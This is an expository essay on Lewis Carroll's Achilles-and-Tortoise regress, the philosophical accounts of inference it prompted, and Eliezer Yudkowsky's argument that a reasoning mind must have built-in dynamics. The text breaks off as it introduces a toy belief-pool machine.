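# Lewis Carroll's Tortoise and the claim that a mind must be created already in motion

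## Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise

*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), by Lewis Carroll, is a three-page dialogue in which the Tortoise accepts the two premises of a valid argument and every further premise that Achilles offers, but never accepts the conclusion. Carroll was the pen-name of Charles Lutwidge Dodgson (1832–1898), who wrote the *Alice* books, lectured in mathematics at Christ Church, Oxford, until 1881, and gave much of his last decade to logic. Philosophers have long used the story to test accounts of what drawing a conclusion involves. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, used it to argue that no argument can move a mind that lacks a built-in process for drawing conclusions and acting on them.

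The puzzle needs a few terms from logic, and one everyday example will supply most of them. Suppose someone reasons like this:

- If today is Sunday, the library stays shut.
- Today is Sunday.
- So the library stays shut.

The first two lines are premises, the statements from which the reasoner draws the conclusion in the third line. The argument is valid, which means that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. It would still be valid if today were Tuesday, even though one premise would then be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis Carroll* quotes a joke Carroll made about this in the 1890 preface to one of his geometry books. A Mrs. Bond asks her ducks what sauce they would like to be eaten with. The ducks object that they don't want to be killed, and she replies, with what Carroll calls perfect logic, that they are wandering from the point.

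A rule of inference lets us infer one statement from others. The library argument uses modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Here P is "today is Sunday" and Q is "the library stays shut". The rule is not a third premise, just as the rule for how a bishop moves is not one of the chess pieces.

Later parts of the argument also depend on a distinction from the theory of action between belief and desire. A belief is a state of taking something to be true, and it is mistaken if that thing is false. A desire is a state of wanting something to be true. If it is false, the desire is merely unsatisfied, and it inclines the person to make it true.

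### What happens in the dialogue

Carroll borrowed his characters from Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC. Zeno argued that the fastest runner can never catch the slowest. In Aristotle's report of the paradox, which the University of Hong Kong's *Achilles and the Tortoise* (1997) reproduces, the pursuer must first reach the place where the other runner started, but by then the other runner has moved on a little, and so on without end. When Carroll's dialogue opens, Achilles has already won the race and is sitting on the Tortoise's back. He answers Zeno with the Latin phrase *solvitur ambulando* ("it is solved by walking") and explains that he got there because the distances kept diminishing.

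The Tortoise then offers him a different race-course. Most people think they can finish this one in two or three steps, it says, although it really consists of infinitely many distances, "each one longer than the previous one". The course turns out to be a piece of reasoning from the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which shows how to construct an equilateral triangle on a given line. Towards the end of that proof Euclid has established that two of the triangle's sides are each equal to the third, and he concludes that they are equal to each other. The Tortoise has Achilles enter the reasoning in his notebook as three lettered statements, which run, in slightly modernised wording:

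- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Both agree that Z follows logically from A and B, and that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then describes two kinds of reader who might not accept Z. The first accepts the if-then statement (Carroll calls it the "hypothetical") that if A and B are true then Z must be true, but does not accept A and B. This reader is like someone who sees that the library argument is valid but thinks today is Tuesday. The second accepts A and B but rejects the hypothetical. Achilles has little patience with either and thinks both had better take up football. But when the Tortoise suggests that neither of them is "as yet under any logical necessity to accept Z", he says "Quite so". He has therefore allowed that a person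 who accepts both premises but rejects the hypothetical is, so far, free to withhold the conclusion.

The Tortoise now asks Achilles to treat it as the reader who accepts A and B but rejects the hypothetical, and to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles does the obvious thing and asks it to accept the hypothetical as well:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees on the condition that Achilles write C in the notebook with the rest. Achilles thinks he is finished, and remarks that the final line should be labeled D instead of Z, since it comes right after the other three. If you accept A and B and C, he says, you must accept Z.

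"And why must I?" asks the Tortoise.

Because it follows from them, says Achilles: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that he has just uttered another hypothetical. Someone who failed to see that this one was true might accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. Achilles calls such obtuseness "phenomenal", which is fair, but he admits that it is possible, and asks the Tortoise to grant one more statement:

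- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants it, again once it is on paper. Achilles puts his pencil away and announces that they have reached the end of the course. The Tortoise wonders what would happen if it still refused. Then, says Achilles, "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it". It would tell the Tortoise that, having accepted A and B and C and D, it must accept Z. The Tortoise answers that "whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down", and has him enter that too:

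- (E) If A, B, C and D are all true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise adds that it need not accept Z until it grants E. The narrator then leaves on business at the bank. When he returns some months later, Achilles is still sitting on the Tortoise's back and writing in his notebook, which is nearly full. By the Tortoise's count, they have just written down step one thousand and one, and several million remain. The piece ends with two puns: the Tortoise proposes that Achilles call himself "Taught-Us", and Achilles, in despair, suggests "A Kill-Ease" for the Tortoise.

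The Tortoise is hard to answer because it concedes so much. Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, notes that it accepts C, and accepts it as a truth of logic, but only on condition that C is written in the notebook as a further premise. It is hard to see how anyone in that position could fail to accept Z. Achilles cannot look for evidence on a disputed point, as he could with an ordinary sceptic, because once the game is under way the Tortoise disputes nothing he has put to it.

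### The pattern in symbols

Each round has the same form. The Tortoise has accepted some list of statements, and before it will accept Z it wants one more.

| Already accepted | Wanted before Z |
| --- | --- |
| A, B | C: (A ∧ B) → Z |
| A, B, C | D: (A ∧ B ∧ C) → Z |
| A, B, C, D | E: (A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D) → Z |

The sign ∧ stands for "and", and → for "if … then". To continue past the letters that Carroll used, write H₁ for C, H₂ for D, H₃ for E and so on. Then for every number n after the first:

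Hₙ = (A ∧ B ∧ H₁ ∧ … ∧ Hₙ₋₁) → Z

This endless series is the regress. It starts as soon as whatever links the premises to the conclusion must itself become a further premise.

Achilles could not have brought the Tortoise to accept Z by adding entries to the list in his notebook, however many he added. The Tortoise in effect requires that, before it accepts Z, the list include a hypothetical whose "if" part contains everything on the list. No list can meet that requirement, because the hypothetical would itself be on the list and so would have to occur inside its own "if" part, which is impossible for any statement.

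The remark about ever longer distances is also literally true. If each hypothetical is written out in full, with only A, B and Z standing for propositions, C contains three of these letters, D six and E twelve. The number keeps doubling, so the tenth hypothetical contains 1,536. In Zeno's race, the distances shrink. If Achilles runs ten times as fast as the Tortoise and gives it a start of 100 metres, he has to cover 100 metres, then 10 metres, then 1 metre and so on, and he catches it after a little over 111 metres. An infinite number of shrinking stretches can have a finite sum, which is the mathematics behind *solvitur ambulando*, but the Tortoise's stretches grow, so their sum has no limit.

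Modus ponens enters at the second round. Let P stand for "A and B" and Q for Z. Once the Tortoise has accepted C, it holds both P and "if P then Q", which is all it needs to infer Q by modus ponens. Instead, it asks for D, which amounts to "if P, and if P then Q, then Q". D is a truth of logic, so similar to modus ponens that it is easily mistaken for the rule. But D is a statement, and accepting it or writing it down is not the same as inferring Q from P and "if P then Q".

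The same thing could happen outside a library. A friend agrees that it is Sunday and that the library stays shut on Sundays, but will not agree that it is shut today. When told that if both of those things are true, then the library is shut today, he agrees with that too, and goes on waiting at the door. Anyone talking to him would soon stop supplying premises and begin to wonder what was wrong with him.

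### Publication, and Carroll's silence about the moral

Carr​oll's dialogue appeared on pages 278 to 280 of the April 1895 issue of *Mind*, in the notes section at the back. *Mind* was the leading British philosophy journal, then edited by G. F. Stout. The dialogue was Carroll's second contribution in two years. The first, "A Logical Paradox" (1894), concerned three barbers, Allen, Brown and Carr. If Allen is out, Brown is out; and if Carr is out, then if Allen is out, Brown is in. The puzzle was whether Carr can ever leave the shop, and the answer depended on how to handle one if-then statement inside another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of the eminent logicians of the day responded with articles.

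In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their introduction to a volume of essays on the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi say that no reply was published or reached Carroll in his lifetime, and that more than 120 years of later discussion have produced no accepted resolution. Carroll's barbershop article, signed with the same pen-name, drew replies at once, so his fame as a children's author does not readily explain the early silence, though it did keep many contemporaries from taking his logic books seriously.

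A likelier reason is that Carroll didn't explain in the dialogue what it was for. He had closed the barbershop article with a note calling its puzzle "a very real difficulty in the Theory of Hypotheticals" and asking logicians to come to some agreement. The Tortoise's story ends on its puns, with no such note. Abeles and Moktefi know of only one place where he commented on its purpose, his correspondence with Stout, and they report that many scholars doubt he had a specific purpose. They see the piece as part of his long work on hypotheticals, and connect it with his controversy between 1892 and 1894 with John Cook Wilson, the professor of logic at Oxford, who held that hypotheticals are not propositions. The notebook may reflect that quarrel, since the Tortoise's game depends on entering hypotheticals on the same list as A and B, but this is a guess about Carroll's motives that the dialogue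 doesn't settle.

Carroll did not state a moral, so readers have supplied their own, of which Engel counts at least four kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Carroll was the first to recognise that treating a rule of inference as a further premise sets off an infinite regress. Other readers draw lessons about how people understand or justify the rules they reason by.

These all concern reasoning, as the dialogue itself appears to. The Tortoise has no trouble acting, since it dictates, argues, makes puns and carries Achilles on its back, but it never comes to believe Z. Some readers have nevertheless extended the regress from belief to conduct. *Norms, reasons and reasoning*, a guide to the literature on the regress, reports wide agreement that it shows something important about how knowing a principle, whether of logic or of conduct, connects with acting on it. *La logique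 peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* ("Can logic move the mind?") compares Carroll's regress with a similar one for practical inference, the kind of reasoning that is supposed to end in action.

A second Tortoise might accept that it ought to keep its promises and that it promised to return Achilles' notebook, sincerely conclude that it ought to return the notebook, and still not return it. Carroll's Tortoise supports the inference claim, that drawing a conclusion takes a disposition or process that is not one more accepted premise. The second Tortoise would have to support the action claim, that acting on a conclusion also takes such a disposition or process. The question is whether the regress in Carroll's notebook supports the action claim at all or concerns only the drawing of conclusions.

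## What the regress shows about inference

Carroll's Tortoise never reaches a conclusion, so its case bears first of all on how anyone reaches one. The dialogue is a story, but it converts easily into an argument:

1. To infer Z from A and B, a person must accept a link between them, namely that Z follows from A and B.
2. Whatever a person must accept in order to infer Z is one more premise of the inference.
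3. So accepting the link only lengthens the list of premises. The person then needs a new link from the longer list to Z, and then another, without end.
4. But people do infer things.

Statement 3 follows from statements 1 and 2, and if it were true, nobody could infer anything. People do make inferences, so either 1 or 2 is false. The Tortoise's series would prevent inference because every step has to come before Z, not simply because the series is endless. Someone who believes that snow is white could go on to believe that it is true that snow is white, that it is true that this is true, and so on forever, but they don't have to finish that series before believing that snow is white.

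*Constructivism and particularism*, a chapter on practical reasoning, calls it the received view that we cannot treat rules of inference merely as premises. Philosophers disagree about what to put in place of the extra premises.

### Three questions about Z

Engel, following G. F. Schueler, who wrote a practical version of the dialogue, separates three questions:

- Do A and B imply Z?
- Given good reasons to believe A and B, is it reasonable to believe Z?
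- If it is reasonable, what moves anyone's mind to believe Z?

Each goes with its own reading of the regress.

Whether A and B imply Z is a question for logic, where the regress is about formal systems. Logicians set up a formal system by listing its signs, specifying which strings of signs count as formulas, and laying down axioms and rules of inference. Every line of a proof is either an axiom, which needs no support, or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Without rules, every line has to be an axiom, so the system can prove only its axioms. Adding more axioms, even all of Achilles' hypotheticals, won't let it prove Z unless Z is itself an axiom. Systems of natural deduction, which go back to Gerhard Gentzen, can prove every theorem of elementary logic using rules without any axioms.

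Carroll could not have put it like this. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, points out that Carroll and his contemporaries placed statements and licences to infer on a single level, and that the mature idea of a formal system came decades later, with Rudolf Carnap, Kurt Gödel and others. Carroll did see that some distinction was needed. In correspondence with Stout, quoted by Engel, he wrote that his paradox depended on three things about a hypothetical: the truth of its "if" part, the truth of its "then" part, and "the validity of the sequence". Engel reads this as the distinction between premises and rules. But Carroll called all three "distinct propositions", and Achilles can write a proposition in his notebook as another premise.

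The Tortoise agrees that Z follows. A formal system with all its rules in place does not infer anything, because the rules determine what counts as a proof but somebody still has to write one.

One reading of the regress is about justification, or whether it is reasonable to believe Z. W. V. Quine used the regress this way in 1936 against Carnap's view that logical truths hold by convention. Suppose we have agreed that whenever three statements fit the modus ponens pattern, the first two imply the third. To apply this convention to three particular statements, we note that they fit the pattern, and that if they fit the pattern then the first two imply the third, and we conclude that the first two do imply the third. But this is itself a modus ponens step, so we have used the rule to apply the convention that was supposed to give us the rule.

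Someone might also ask what justifies any rule of inference. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Engel's essay discusses, answered that certain basic rules justify themselves because they fix the meanings of words such as "if" in a balanced way, so that what we may conclude from an if-then statement matches what we needed in order to assert it. Engel is willing to suppose that some such answer works. But the Tortoise could accept that answer, agree that it has every right to infer Z, and still not infer it.

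A rule of logic also differs from advice about what to believe. Modus ponens relates statements and does not mention anybody's beliefs. Engel, who credits the point to Gilbert Harman and John Broome, turns it into advice this way: you ought (to believe Q, if you believe P and believe that if P then Q). The "ought" covers the whole if-then statement. Suppose someone believes that the library stays shut on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and then sees readers walking in through its front door. She should not conclude that it is shut. She can follow the advice by giving up one of her premises instead. But nothing in the story gives the Tortoise a reason to give up A or B, and it does not want to. So it ought to believe Z, and it more or less says that it should.

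That leaves the psychological question of what moves a mind to believe Z. Engel borrows a distinction from the theory of action. A normative reason counts in favour of doing or believing something, and a motivating reason actually moves the person to do or believe it. If you mistake a glass of petrol for water, you have a normative reason not to drink it, but that reason won't move you. A person can likewise have a normative reason to believe something without being moved by it. In Engel's example, a man believes P, and believes that if P then Q, but has sworn to his mother that he will never believe Q. Another man might believe Q only because it is his favourite proposition.

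Strengthening the statements in the notebook doesn't help either. Engel lets the Tortoise accept that it is a norm of correct reasoning to draw the conclusion of any modus ponens argument whose premises one accepts, and that this norm has an absolute rational justification. Both statements are much stronger than C, but the Tortoise just adds them to the list and still doesn't draw the conclusion.

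### Inferring as an ability

Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, retold the story with a teacher and a pupil. The pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gives him one hypothetical after another, as Achilles did, and the pupil recites them but still doesn't see it. Ryle writes that the pupil "considers reasons, but he fails to reason".

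Ryle thinks the teacher wrongly assumed that knowing how to reason consists in knowing certain truths. He distinguishes knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something, and he counts knowing a rule of inference as knowing how. Someone knows modus ponens if she makes inferences of that form and spots bad ones, whether or not she could state the rule. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote any logic down. Ryle therefore rejects statement 1 of the argument. A person who infers Z from A and B must be able to make that inference, but doesn't need to accept anything about the connection between them.

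Ryle supports this with the example of a chess player. A strong player could teach a weak one every rule and tactical maxim she can think of, and the weak player could memorize them all and still play badly. Even if the right maxim came to mind at the right moment, Ryle argues, he might not see that it was the right one or how to apply it. Teaching him a further truth about how to apply maxims only raises the same problem about that truth. Ryle thinks it doesn't help to say that good reasoners know the logician's formulas "implicitly", since a person could have that implicit knowledge and still reason foolishly in practice.

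Peter Winch also concluded in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that learning to infer is learning to do something, not just being taught about logical relations between propositions. *Constructivism and particularism* finds this idea before Carroll, in Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant observes that if applying a rule always required another rule, there would be no end to the rules needed. He concluded that judgment, the capacity to bring cases under rules, is a talent that people can practise but can't be taught.

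The main objection is that "ability" only names what the Tortoise lacks. Simchen asks how anyone could acknowledge a licence to infer without treating the inference as licensed, and complains that Ryle's answer amounts to pointing at someone who behaves like the Tortoise. Engel reports a related worry from Dummett, that understanding a word like "if" isn't much like being able to swim, because a speaker has some awareness of what her use of the word amounts to, while a person can swim without any such awareness of her strokes.

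These objections show that Ryle's account is incomplete, but not that the missing ability is a piece of information. Ryle denied that acting intelligently requires inner acts of apprehending truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* cautions that one cannot recast this denial, on his behalf, as an argument that inner states of grasping propositions play no part in separating intelligent from unintelligent behaviour, since putting the dispute in terms of such states already begs the question against him.

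### Believing one thing on the basis of another

Barry Stroud's 1979 version doesn't appeal to intelligence or skill, and it shows more clearly why adding another belief can't be the answer.

Anna and Ben both believe that today is Sunday, that the library is closed on Sundays, and that it is closed today. Anna inferred the third belief from the other two. Ben never put those two together, and believes the library is closed today because a neighbour told him so. The difference can't be explained by a linking belief that if the first two beliefs are true, then the library is closed today. Ben can have that belief too and still rely on his neighbour's word. Adding a belief about the linking belief does not help either. Ben can share any list of beliefs we give Anna and still rely on his neighbour.

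Stroud concludes, in a passage that Engel quotes, that when a person holds one belief on the basis of others, there must always be some "non propositional" factor at work, which is not a further statement that the person accepts. He accepts that people can have linking beliefs, but argues that having one doesn't by itself make a person hold the one belief on the basis of the others. The examples of Anna and Ben also show that a person can believe the conclusion without having inferred it, as Ben does. The dialogue hides this because the Tortoise never comes to believe Z, which makes the trouble seem to lie in *getting* the belief.

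Engel thinks the most plausible candidate for the factor, on a view like this, is habit, meaning that people just do go from premises of this sort to conclusions of this sort. He objects that habit explains why people infer but not why their reasons are good, since bad habits of thought move people just as effectively. Dummett made the same point against Wittgenstein's remark that at some stage we can only say "this is simply what we do". He argued that if we came to believe our reasons had force only because we reason that way, that belief would give us no reason to keep doing so. This is a serious objection to habit as a theory of good reasoning, but a weaker one against Stroud. His claim was about what it takes to hold one belief on the basis of another, which people also do when they reason badly.

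### Boghossian's Taking Condition

Inferring may still seem to involve more than habit or some other factor that produces beliefs. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) starts with a man who wakes up and recalls that it rained in the night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. Why is this an inference, and not just one thought causing another? Boghossian compares the man with a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, though he does not infer the second from the first.

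Boghossian answers that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. He calls this the Taking Condition. It also helps explain other cases. A mathematician should be troubled to learn that her argument makes its conclusion merely probable, while a scientist may not mind, and the natural explanation is that they took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. If someone claims to have inferred Fermat's Last Theorem in one step from the basic axioms of arithmetic, we doubt that this could be an inference at all, let alone a justified one, because without the long proof that Andrew Wiles found, no ordinary person could take those axioms to support the theorem.

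So Boghossian keeps something like statement 1 and rejects statement 2. On his view, the reasoner does take the premises to support the conclusion, but this taking cannot be another premise, because that would start Carroll's regress. Most of his paper shows how hard it is to say what else it could be.

Children's reasoning suggests that the taking is not a belief that the premises justify the conclusion. Luke, a child playing hide-and-seek, sees Drew's bicycle against a tree, thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and decides that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke probably has no beliefs about premises and justification. A simpler belief, that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet, is the same kind of hypothetical as Achilles' C. Calling it a background belief doesn't help, because the difference is that a person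 bases the conclusion on a premise and not on a background belief, and basing is what needs explaining. An intuition that the conclusion follows would avoid this problem, since an intuition is not a belief, but Boghossian can't see how having it would make the inference justified unless the person then inferred something from it.

He is most attracted to the idea that inferring is following a rule, a view that Broome also holds. He considers a rule for answering at once any email that calls for an answer. To follow this rule, rather than just happen to answer promptly, one must apparently have the rule in mind, notice that such an email has arrived, and conclude that one must answer now. But drawing that conclusion is an inference. If every inference consists in following a rule, and following a rule takes an inference, then no one can begin, and Carroll's regress returns with rules in place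 of the extra premises.

The regress would stop if following a rule were just being disposed to behave as it prescribes. Boghossian objects that a person's following modus ponens is supposed to explain why she has the disposition, and a disposition can't explain itself. He allows that automatic processes below the level of awareness may account for quick, effortless reasoning, but not for deliberate reasoning that a person can give reasons for.

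Since so many versions of the taking are in trouble, the Taking Condition itself may be at fault. If the taking can be neither a belief nor any state short of belief, there is at least a presumptive case that inference can be blind, meaning that people can reason from A and B to Z without taking A and B to support Z. Wright (2012), in a reply to Boghossian, agrees that the prospects are poor for any account that has to meet the Taking Condition, and recommends dropping the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, grants that takings may be coherent, but argues that they can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference, and that we can understand inference without them.

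Critics who give up the condition still need another way to tell the depressive's case from a real inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test for any theory, modelled on G. E. Moore's observation that it is absurd to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". It is similarly absurd to say "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so", and a good account of inference should explain why. *Inference and the taking condition* (2018) keeps the condition but makes the taking an aspect of the attitude of believing, so no separate belief starts a regress.

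Boghossian and his critics still disagree about whether the reasoner must appreciate the support that the premises give. That disagreement matters less here, because none of them thinks that adding another premise would get the reasoner to the conclusion.

### Simchen's self-citing premise

The numbered argument has another weak point. It assumes that each new link covers only the statements that were already on the list. Simchen asks why Achilles should agree to that. He could have offered this in place of C:

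- (C′) If A and B and C′ are true, Z must be true.

A hypothetical written out in full cannot contain itself, but it can cite itself by its label in the notebook. C′ does this by stating that Z follows from A, B and C′. Once the Tortoise has accepted A, B and C′, it cannot ask for the statement that Z follows from them, because C′ is that statement. If it withholds agreement from that statement, it both accepts and does not accept C′, which is impossible.

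Unfortunately, hypotheticals of this kind can prove anything. Let G be the statement "If A and B and G are true, the moon is made of green cheese". Suppose that A, B and G are all true. Then the moon is made of green cheese. So we have shown that *if* A, B and G are true, the moon is made of green cheese. But this is G, and we have proved it without assuming anything. Since A and B are true as well, the moon is made of green cheese. Logicians know this as Curry's paradox, and the Tortoise could fairly refuse C′ because of it. Simchen gets around the problem with a pair of hypotheticals that cite each other:

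- (C″) If A and B and C‴ are true, Z must be true.
- (C‴) If A and B and C″ are true, Z must be true.

If the Tortoise accepts all four statements but not that Z follows from them together, it cannot accept that Z follows from any three of them, so it has not accepted C″ or C‴ after all. The green-cheese proof no longer works, because it now needs both hypotheticals as premises as well as A and B.

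This is clever, and it leaves the Tortoise with nothing further to request. But the Tortoise can still agree that Z follows from everything in the notebook and not believe Z. Simchen accepts this. He says the cause of this failure or refusal to draw the conclusion may be an interesting question about "tortoise psychology", but it poses no threat to rules. So the gap between accepting that Z follows and believing Z does not depend on the regress, since it remains after the regress is stopped.

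Simchen thinks a rule is a representation of behaviour, which people use to explain, predict or teach it, and not an ingredient in the behaviour. The school rule for addition doesn't settle whether someone adding 57 and 68 should start with the tens or the units, so there seems to be little reason to suppose that the rule is at work inside the person adding. Simchen thinks Ryle made this mistake when he wrote that rules must live before anyone can stuff them. For Simchen, accepting that a licence is in force is the same as treating the behaviour as licensed.

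But a person can treat an inference as licensed without making it, just as a driver can see that the light is green, agree that she may go, and stay where she is. Nor does a representation of how people reason explain why they reason that way. Simchen's warning against picturing a rule at work inside the reasoner is more convincing. We should not assume that whatever takes a person from A and B to Z contains a copy of modus ponens.

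### What the inference claim is, exactly

However many statements a person accepts, including statements of logic, accepting them is not the same as inferring the conclusion Z from them. To infer Z, she must also move from accepting those statements to accepting Z, and the disposition or process by which she does this is not her acceptance of another premise.

The claim applies to every inference, not just the occasional one where a reasoner runs out of links. The case of Anna and Ben supports the claim without involving a series of links.

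The disposition may be part of understanding the premises. Max Black held that the words "understanding and accepting the premises but not accepting the conclusion" describe nothing when the argument is a plain modus ponens. On his view, someone who won't go from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" either doesn't understand "if" or isn't sincere. If he is right, Carroll's Tortoise is impossible as described, because accepting an if-then statement partly consists in being ready to use it. This is compatible with the inference claim, since the readiness would come with accepting the premises but would not be a further premise.

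Black's view is plausible for very short steps but fails for long ones. Plenty of people have understood "if" and accepted the axioms of arithmetic, which they also understood, without believing Fermat's Last Theorem. Engel adds that even a correct account of what "if" means would not by itself explain how anyone infers.

The inference claim has no bearing on whether modus ponens is valid. The Tortoise never disputes its validity, and whether "P" and "if P then Q" can be true while "Q" is false does not depend on what goes on in anyone's head. The claim also does not settle whether we are justified in using the rule. That question needs a separate answer, such as Dummett's, because being disposed to reason in a certain way does not justify reasoning that way. Saul Kripke and Romina Padró ask whether someone who lacked a rule of inference could adopt it, which is a different question.

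The claim also applies to bad reasoning. Some people infer "it rained" from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet". This is a fallacy, since a street-cleaning lorry may have wet the streets. But these people too have a disposition that takes them from premises to a conclusion, and, as in a logician, that disposition is not an extra premise.

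## The 2008 argument that a mind must be created already in motion

Ryle said that an ability takes a person from premises to a conclusion, and Stroud said only that whatever does this is not another statement. Yudkowsky came to the question from artificial intelligence, where somebody has to build whatever draws the conclusion, and he described it as a physical process. He developed the idea in several blog posts. In the best known, *Created Already In Motion* (1 July 2008), he retells Carroll's dialogue and says what the Tortoise's mind would need to reach Z.

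The post is the sixth of 38 on the main list of Yudkowsky's *Metaethics Sequence*, most of which appeared between 20 June and 22 August 2008. Metaethics asks what moral judgements are about and whether they can be true, and the list includes titles such as "Is Morality Preference?" and "Is Morality Given?". These questions mattered to Yudkowsky because of AI. He rejected the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and do it even if nobody had built it to. If that hope were sound, people could build the machine first and reason with it afterwards. The Tortoise poses a problem for that plan because it grants every premise Achilles asks for and still doesn't accept the conclusion.

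### Reasoners as engines

The earlier post *A Priori*, which does not mention Carroll, is mostly about Occam's razor, the principle that when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true. The razor's past success can't justify it to someone who doubts it, because the hypothesis that it will stop working on some day in October 2027 fits the record just as well. We prefer the hypothesis that it will keep working because that one is simpler, which already assumes the razor. Yudkowsky thinks that every defence of the razor is circular in this way.

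Philosophers often call such principles a priori, meaning that people can know them independently of experience. Yudkowsky complains that the label doesn't explain how a brain comes to have accurate beliefs. He asks why, if brains could produce truths without looking at anything, a thirsty hunter-gatherer couldn't use this talent to find water. He starts from the idea that thinking is physical. When a person works out that 1 + 1 = 2, an observer with good enough instruments could in principle watch it happen in her neurons.

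Yudkowsky treats the brain as an engine that produces beliefs, so a mind that breaks a rule of rationality is like an engine that doesn't run because a part is missing. People usually talk about these rules as if they were social rules, he says, and about anyone who breaks them as if they were cheating. Achilles has something of this attitude when he warns that Logic will take the Tortoise by the throat. Yudkowsky writes that if a mind doesn't implement modus ponens, meaning it isn't built to do what the rule describes, it can accept "A" and "if A then B" all day long without ever producing "B". Trying to justify modus ponens to such a mind, he says, is like trying to argue a rock into becoming a mind. Brains did develop from matter that could not think, but through natural selection rather than argument.

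### Explaining one black box by another

Yudkowsky gave Achilles' mistake a name in *Passing the Recursive Buck*, published on 16 June 2008, two weeks before he wrote about the Tortoise. In his example, someone runs into a burning orphanage to save a child and wonders afterwards what made him do it. His empathy with children can't be the whole explanation, because he would have let the orphanage burn if there had been a nuclear weapon to disarm next door. Nor can it be his fear, because he overcame it. It seems that an extra self must have chosen between these motives. But if he explains that self's choice by adding a further self behind it, he has only explained one black box, a thing whose workings he can't see, with another, and he can go on doing this forever.

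The solution is to look inside the first box. Yudkowsky's clearest example is vision. Light enters the eyes, and somehow a person sees an apple. Neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles signals from the eyes, turn those signals into usable information themselves, so no second visual cortex has to look at the first. Anyone who knows even roughly how this happens can explain sight without imagining a little man in the head who watches a screen and points out the apples, and who would need an even smaller man in his own head to see them.

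Each of Achilles' hypotheticals needs another behind it, just as each of the little men does. In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky says that the cure for this kind of regress is sometimes hard to find, but generally consists in ending it immediately. In the Tortoise's case, this means supplying whatever takes a mind from A and B to Z before anyone asks for C.

The Tortoise's case is somewhat different. The man did run into the orphanage, and people do see apples, so in those cases only an explanation of what happened is missing. The Tortoise never infers Z, and no explanation would make it do so, though a good account of what happens in ordinary reasoners could tell us what the Tortoise lacks.

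### What Hofstadter had already said

Yudkowsky quotes one earlier writer on the dialogue, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) reprints it just before the second chapter. Hofstadter observes that whenever Achilles proposes a rule of inference, the Tortoise "immediately flattens" it into "a mere string of the system", meaning a row of signs. A small formal system from the same book shows what goes wrong when someone turns a rule into a string.

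The system has only three signs: p, q and the hyphen. One of its starting strings is `--p-q---`, which a reader can take to mean that 2 plus 1 equals 3. Its rule lets anyone who has a string add one hyphen to both the second and third groups. Applying the rule once gives `--p--q----`, or 2 plus 2 equals 4. If someone writes the rule on the same sheet of paper, below the strings, the sheet gains a line, but the string for 2 plus 3 will not appear until somebody follows the rule and writes it down.

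Hofstadter also says why real reasoners don't get stuck. In a later chapter he asks where the meaning of a message is located. A gramophone record is no use without a record player, and an inscription is no use to someone who can't tell what language it is in. If a reader needed a second message explaining how to decode the first, they would need a third explaining how to decode the second, and so on. Hofstadter recognizes this as Carroll's regress and answers that it stops because our intelligence belongs to our brains, which are physical objects that evolution shaped, obey the laws of physics, and "run without being told how to run".

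That is the core of Yudkowsky's answer, published almost thirty years earlier. Yudkowsky quotes the remark about strings but not the one about brains. Hofstadter wanted to explain why people succeed in understanding messages and following rules. But Yudkowsky used the idea to explain failure. If reasoning depends on physical structure, then a thing without that structure won't reason, whatever anyone tells it. He also extended the point from believing to acting, using the made-up word "fuzzle".

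### Belief pools and dynamics

Yudkowsky doesn't define "belief pool", but he evidently uses it to mean the statements that a mind accepts at a given time. Achilles' notebook is a written copy of part of the Tortoise's belief pool.

*Created Already In Motion* defines a dynamic as a property of how a physical cognitive system develops over time. A dynamic happens inside the system and is distinct from the data that the system stores and works on. Yudkowsky added this definition after publication because he hadn't been clear. No one can write a dynamic on paper, he explains, because the paper will just lie there. A sentence that describes a dynamic isn't dynamic either. To make the text dynamic, he would have had to write a Java applet, a small program that ran in web pages at the time.

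He says the Tortoise needs a dynamic that adds Y to its belief pool whenever the pool contains X and "if X then Y". Without this dynamic, which a rock also lacks, people can keep adding premises and hypotheticals forever without reaching Y. He concludes that a mind must be created already in motion, because no argument, however compelling, can give dynamics to a static thing, just as no computer program can run on a rock.

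The rock is a vivid but imprecise example, because rocks do change as they warm up in the sun and wear away in the rain. A commenter on the post suggested distinguishing the dynamics of physics from the dynamics of a human brain, and some such distinction is necessary. A rock has neither beliefs nor a process that works on them. The Tortoise is a better example because it accepts every statement that Achilles gives it. It must therefore already have at least one dynamic, which adds statements to its belief pool once it has agreed to them. It lacks the dynamic that would take it from those statements to Z.

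### A toy machine

A simple machine with a belief pool and a clock illustrates the difference. When someone types in a statement, the machine adds it to the pool, and at each tick it carries out any other dynamics it has. Let P be "today is Sunday" and Q be "the library stays shut".

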